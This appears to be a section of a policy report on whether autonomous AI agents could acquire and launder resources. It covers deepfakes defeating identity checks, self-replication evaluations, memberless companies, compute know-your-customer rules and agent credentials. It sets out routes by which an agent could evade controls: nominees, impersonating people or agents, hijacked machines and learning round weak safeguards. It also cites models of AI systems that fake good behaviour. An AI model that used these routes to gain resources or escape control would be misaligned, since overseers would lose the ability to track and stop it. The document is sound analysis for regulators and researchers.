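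There is better evidence that AI can defeat identity checks. Many firms now check customers' identities remotely by comparing a photo or video of them with an identity document. A *deepfake* is a synthetic image, video or voice recording that convincingly imitates a real person. According to the *Horizon Scan*, anyone with a smartphone can make one within minutes, and many AML systems are poorly equipped to detect them. In March 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Law passed on the warning to the dealers it regulates in a notice titled *FATF Publications*.

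Criminals have already used these methods against banks. In one country the FATF doesn't name, they combined details from stolen identity documents with their own to create new identities, used these to open bank accounts, and got past facial recognition. But the FATF gives no count of attempts or successes, so its cases show that the checks can fail, but not how often.

Some of its other examples are less relevant than they look. In the most expensive one, criminals imitated senior executives on a video call and persuaded a finance chief to transfer $25 million, which meant deceiving an employee rather than passing a bank's identity check. In another, fraudsters used deepfakes to register cryptocurrency wallets, but the wallet provider was under foreign sanctions, so its checks were probably not demanding.

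Banks can use AI too. One institution in the *Horizon Scan* asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The institution's software found that the background of the shopfront closely resembled a forged document from an earlier high-risk customer. A fake that looks genuine to a human can therefore still be caught because it resembles another fake, and this risk is greater for anyone who produces fakes in bulk. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* presents a design in which AI agents carry out compliance tasks within fixed rules. Officials in one country describe the contest as a "technological arms race", but nobody has published figures showing who is winning.

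Deepfakes weaken remote identity checks for everybody. They remove part of an AI agent's handicap by giving it an identity to present, which it otherwise lacks. But even if forgers outpace detection, the agent gains no clear advantage over human launderers, who can use the same tools to add to the identities they already have. Launderers can also walk into a branch or pay somebody else to do so.

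### Tests of whether AI systems can acquire resources

Researchers can directly test part of the premise that an AI agent would be at least as able as a launderer. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* is a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. The evaluations cover obtaining the files that make up the model, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The tests take place in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

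The institute's results from the second quarter of 2025 covered seven models. The models were good at using computing providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple simulated identity check, and the institute concluded that they would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human helpers. It expected performance on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the test.

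The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations. The score counts a task as completed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would score about 50%. This is reasonable for some purposes, since an agent may be able to try again, but it overstates a model's ability to open a bank account, because nine failed applications could attract attention.

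The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period, using 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The 60% figure combines different tasks and includes no separate score for the identity check, so it doesn't show that models had learned to pass it.

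The institute warns that success in these simplified tests doesn't guarantee real-world success, which it thought unlikely at the time. A real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But scores were still rising in 2025, so they probably understate what newer models can do. Some models also identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, which would lower their scores below their actual ability.

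These results suggest that an AI agent's weakest point in 2025 was proving its identity, and that a cooperative human could have supplied that proof. They are far from showing that an agent matches a professional launderer, who has contacts, a legal identity and years of practice.

The evaluations also measure what models can do when someone gives them the task. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, so the word "determined" in the second premise was still an assumption about future systems. The argument would also apply if a person gave a model that goal.

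## Where AI agents might meet stronger controls than launderers do

In one respect, an AI agent would face stronger controls than a launderer, contrary to the argument's second premise that the controls would be the same. The city official has a passport and an address, as do most launderers and the nominees they hire. An AI agent has no identity documents and can't open an account or sign a contract in its own name. It needs a person or a company before it can own anything, whereas the official hires a nominee to hide behind and could manage without one.

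### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern argues that, once someone has set up the right company, the agent may not need a person any more. An American limited liability company (LLC) has owners called members, who can write most of its internal rules themselves in an *operating agreement*. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
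2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers the system's hardware and any relevant intellectual property to the company.
4. She gives up her membership, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is the legal person, and it can still own property, make contracts and sue. The software directs the company, but Bayern doesn't claim that the software itself becomes a legal person.

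In the main legal reply, Matthew Scherer disputes the fourth step because he thinks courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern answers that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or she could stay within ordinary practice and write an agreement that nobody can change without approvals that are practically impossible to get. One willing state would be enough, because other states normally leave a company's internal governance to the state where it was formed. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says new statutes in Vermont and Wyoming would serve "almost as safe harbors" for his techniques. His fallback options are the strongest part of his case, since they don't depend on a court accepting a company with no members.

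Bayern concedes that regulators could still restrict such a company and a state could dissolve it. The company would also have to hire a lawyer if it were sued, or lose by default. Someone has to create it too, but any existing natural or legal person can do so, according to Bayern's *In the Company of Robots* (2021). An agent that already controlled one company could therefore use it to create another.

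A company with no members is less useful to an agent than it sounds. It has no human owner who can take it back, but it also has no beneficial owner to name when a bank asks for one. Two LLCs that own each other have the same problem, and software has already found hundreds of these circular ownership structures in the British register. The agent could hire someone to be named as the person in control, but that person might then empty the account. Or it could avoid banks by holding cryptocurrency, but then it could deal only with people who accept it.

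Some states have declared that AI systems can't be legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* adds Tennessee, whose bill The Regulatory Review still counted as pending in June 2026. These declarations probably do little against Bayern's technique, because the LLC is already a legal person, so the software doesn't need to be one. The Ohio bill would do more, since it would also bar AI systems from managing a company or controlling property. But on Bayern's reasoning, Ohio's courts would probably leave the internal affairs of a Wyoming company to Wyoming.

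### A rule that doesn't depend on a crime

In an AML check, a bank has to infer a criminal source from a payment that looks as ordinary as the official's consulting fee. If a law instead prohibited any account without a living person accountable for it, a bank could apply the rule without suspecting anybody. It would ask every customer to produce that person and refuse those who couldn't. Nearly all honest customers could comply, though the rule would be hard on people who already struggle to prove who they are.

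The bank could also require the accountable person to appear every year, so that an agent whose helper had died or lost interest would lose the account. A yearly check would be less useful against the official, because the bank would learn little by asking her again whether her money was clean.

A nominee can defeat this rule by appearing at the branch while still taking orders from software. But the law can make his position riskier. Under the Ohio bill, an AI tool's user or developer is responsible for any harm it causes, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Ohio Legislature's analysis adds that any assets associated with an AI system must be attributed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If that person is the nominee, he might be able to withdraw the agent's $300,000 and treat it as his own, and the agent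 couldn't sue him. The official can't easily sue her nominee over a bribe either, but she can confront him in person.

Liability has less effect on people without assets, such as a student who lends her name for $500 and couldn't pay a $300,000 judgment. An AI developer could pay that much, and is more likely than a bank to recognise the system it built. But if anyone can download the model, the developer may not know who is running it.

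### Computing power as a recurring bill

The official could leave her money untouched for five years until people stopped asking questions, but an agent that stops paying for computing power stops running, unless it owns the machines or has stolen the use of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, lists what a system would need to do to spread without human help: earn money, acquire computing resources, install copies of itself and keep them working. A supplier can ask who the customer is each time it sends a bill. If a supplier has a 5% chance each month of discovering that no person is behind an account and closing it, the account has a 54% chance of lasting one year and a 29% chance of lasting two.

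A handful of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the world's computing power, so regulators would have far fewer important firms to supervise than they do among firms that set up companies for customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers to identify their customers, report high-risk ones and keep records.

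In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American suppliers of cloud infrastructure and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The proposal also included audits, government approval of each program, and civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

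The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as not enacted, though the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. The rule was meant to carry out two presidential orders, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. For now, American suppliers seem largely free to decide how carefully they check their customers.

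Even if the rule took effect, it would probably miss most agents. It is aimed at foreign customers, so an agent could avoid it by using an American company. Suppliers would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in training a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. But an existing agent only has to run a model, which takes far less computing power than training one. Egan and Heim likewise wanted a threshold that would exempt customers who weren't developing the most advanced models. A check designed to find agents would have to cover much smaller customers, and therefore many more of them.

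Smaller suppliers weaken the control further. If an agent rents computing power from four suppliers that don't warn one another, and each has a 5% chance of closing its account in any month, the chance that all four close within a year is about 4%. If one careless supplier abroad never closes accounts, strict suppliers elsewhere can limit the agent's computing power but can't cut it off.

Customer checks also miss computers that the agent's company already owns, which need only electricity, a building and somebody to replace broken parts. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes how agents could avoid buying anything by using stolen credentials, or by breaking into other people's machines and running freely available models there. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. Identification rules apply to customers, so they don't cover this kind of theft. Still,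 police can seize servers, and the owner of a hijacked machine may notice and switch it off.

### Credentials for agents

Another approach is to give agents their own identities, traceable to a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a business should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

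By late 2026, several schemes covered parts of this. The first row of the table is based on Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, and the next two on *Provable Authority* (2026). The last two are based on Help Net Security's *Shufti ties AI agent actions to verified owners and permissions* (2026) and The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce*.

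| Scheme | What a business can verify | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which company provides the agent, but not whether its user authorised the action | Draft internet standard that some agents already support |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The user signed an authorisation that matches this transaction | Launched |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent is genuine | Launched |
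| Shufti's Know Your Agent | The agent is linked to a verified person or business, who has set limits on it | Launched in October 2026 |
| Experian's Agent Trust | A verified consumer, a device and an agent belong together | In development, with no release date |

Estonia intends to give AI agents digital identities, and China has announced a single identity framework for them, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

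None of these schemes would expose a competent nominee. A woman who confirms on camera that an agent is hers proves who she is, but not that she controls it. The British ownership register still has the same gap. Shufti's scheme improves on the register by requiring another verified selfie for any action beyond the agreed limits. If an agent made ten payments beyond those limits each week and gave its nominee $5 per selfie, it would spend only $2,600 a year. But it would need her cooperation 520 times, and each time she could refuse or start asking questions.

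A more serious weakness is that an agent doesn't need a credential if it passes for a person. If a company's director cooperates, the agent can log in to the company's bank account as him. Biometric Update's *Indicio* cites a survey in which 68% of IT and security professionals couldn't tell an AI's actions from a person's. An agent might also impersonate another agent. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites tests in which about 80% of websites let fake agent identities through. Both articles present the case made by Indicio, which sells such credentials, so the figures may overstate the problem.

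Genuine credentials can also be misused. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, warns that an attacker can feed a properly authorised agent misleading input to make it use its permissions against the wrong target. An unregistered agent might spend money through a registered one in this way.

Businesses could refuse anyone who is neither a registered agent nor a proven human, but then every human customer would have to prove they are human. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised agents. This is easier for its customers, but it only works on agents the airline can recognise.

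### Growth against removal

Controls don't have to catch every agent to keep the total that agents hold small. Suppose their holdings grow by a fraction *g* each year, and controls remove a fraction *d*. If they start with H₀, then after *n* years they have

Hₙ = H₀ × (1 + g − d)ⁿ

This shrinks whenever *d* is larger than *g*. If agents hold $100 million, *g* is 20% and *d* is 30%, the total falls to $35 million in ten years, although the controls miss 70% of the money every year. If *d* is only 10%, the total grows to $259 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

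Interception rates below 5% give little reason to expect any control to remove 30% a year. The interception rate isn't directly comparable with *d*, though, because it measures seizures against a year's criminal proceeds rather than accumulated holdings.

The formula assumes no new money arrives from outside. If people hand their agents another $5 million every year, the $100 million in the first example shrinks only towards $50 million, where the inflow equals the net loss. If the inflow keeps growing, the total eventually grows too. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves a similar result about agents that copy themselves. The expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, because a growing authorised population keeps producing more of them.

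Larger groups of agents may also grow faster. Crawley and Tanaka use much the same equation for the number of agents, but assume that a larger group is more likely to succeed when its members work together to add new ones. In one of their examples, a group of 16 shrinks while a group of more than about 463 grows, though the individual agents are no more capable. They call this a toy theory and don't claim that any existing group is near such a threshold. If it is roughly right, a control that works in a small trial could fail with a larger group, even if the agents and the control stay the same.

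Controls can also fail by removing the agents that are easiest to catch first. Suppose everyone's holdings still grow by 20% a year before losses. Careless agents hold $95 million of the $100 million and lose 40% of it to controls each year, while well-hidden agents hold the other $5 million and lose 5%.

| Year | Careless agents | Well-hidden agents | Total | Average removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
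| 0 | $95 million | $5 million | $100 million | 38% |
| 5 | $31 million | $10 million | $41 million | 31% |
| 10 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million | 17% |
| 15 | $3 million | $41 million | $44 million | 8% |
| 20 | $1 million | $82 million | $83 million | 5% |

The total falls for the first nine years, so regulators would have good reason to think the controls were working. Even if no agent learns anything, the total then grows to nearly three times its lowest level by year 20, and almost all of it belongs to agents that the controls barely affect.

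If agents do learn, *d* could fall faster. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) compares weak safeguards to antibiotic doses that are too small to kill bacteria and so favour resistant strains. An agent that meets a weak safeguard and survives can work out how to get round it, then pass the method on to unrelated agents in files, prompts or code. Doctors keep some antibiotics in reserve for this reason, and Chassang suggests keeping the models used for monitoring ahead of those in wide use. A bank could similarly keep some of its detection methods out of routine use.

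Harsher penalties might not help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can behave well, behave selfishly, fake good behaviour or escape human control. In its example, behaving well reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it reduces growth by 15%, and evaluators wrongly fail one well-behaved system in ten. If failing reduces a system's growth by 30%, the well-behaved systems grow fastest, but if it reduces growth by 90%, the fakers do, because they always pass the evaluation and some well-behaved systems don't. Similarly, if banks wrongly close the accounts of one registered agent in ten, some honest owners could stop registering their agents and let them log in as people.
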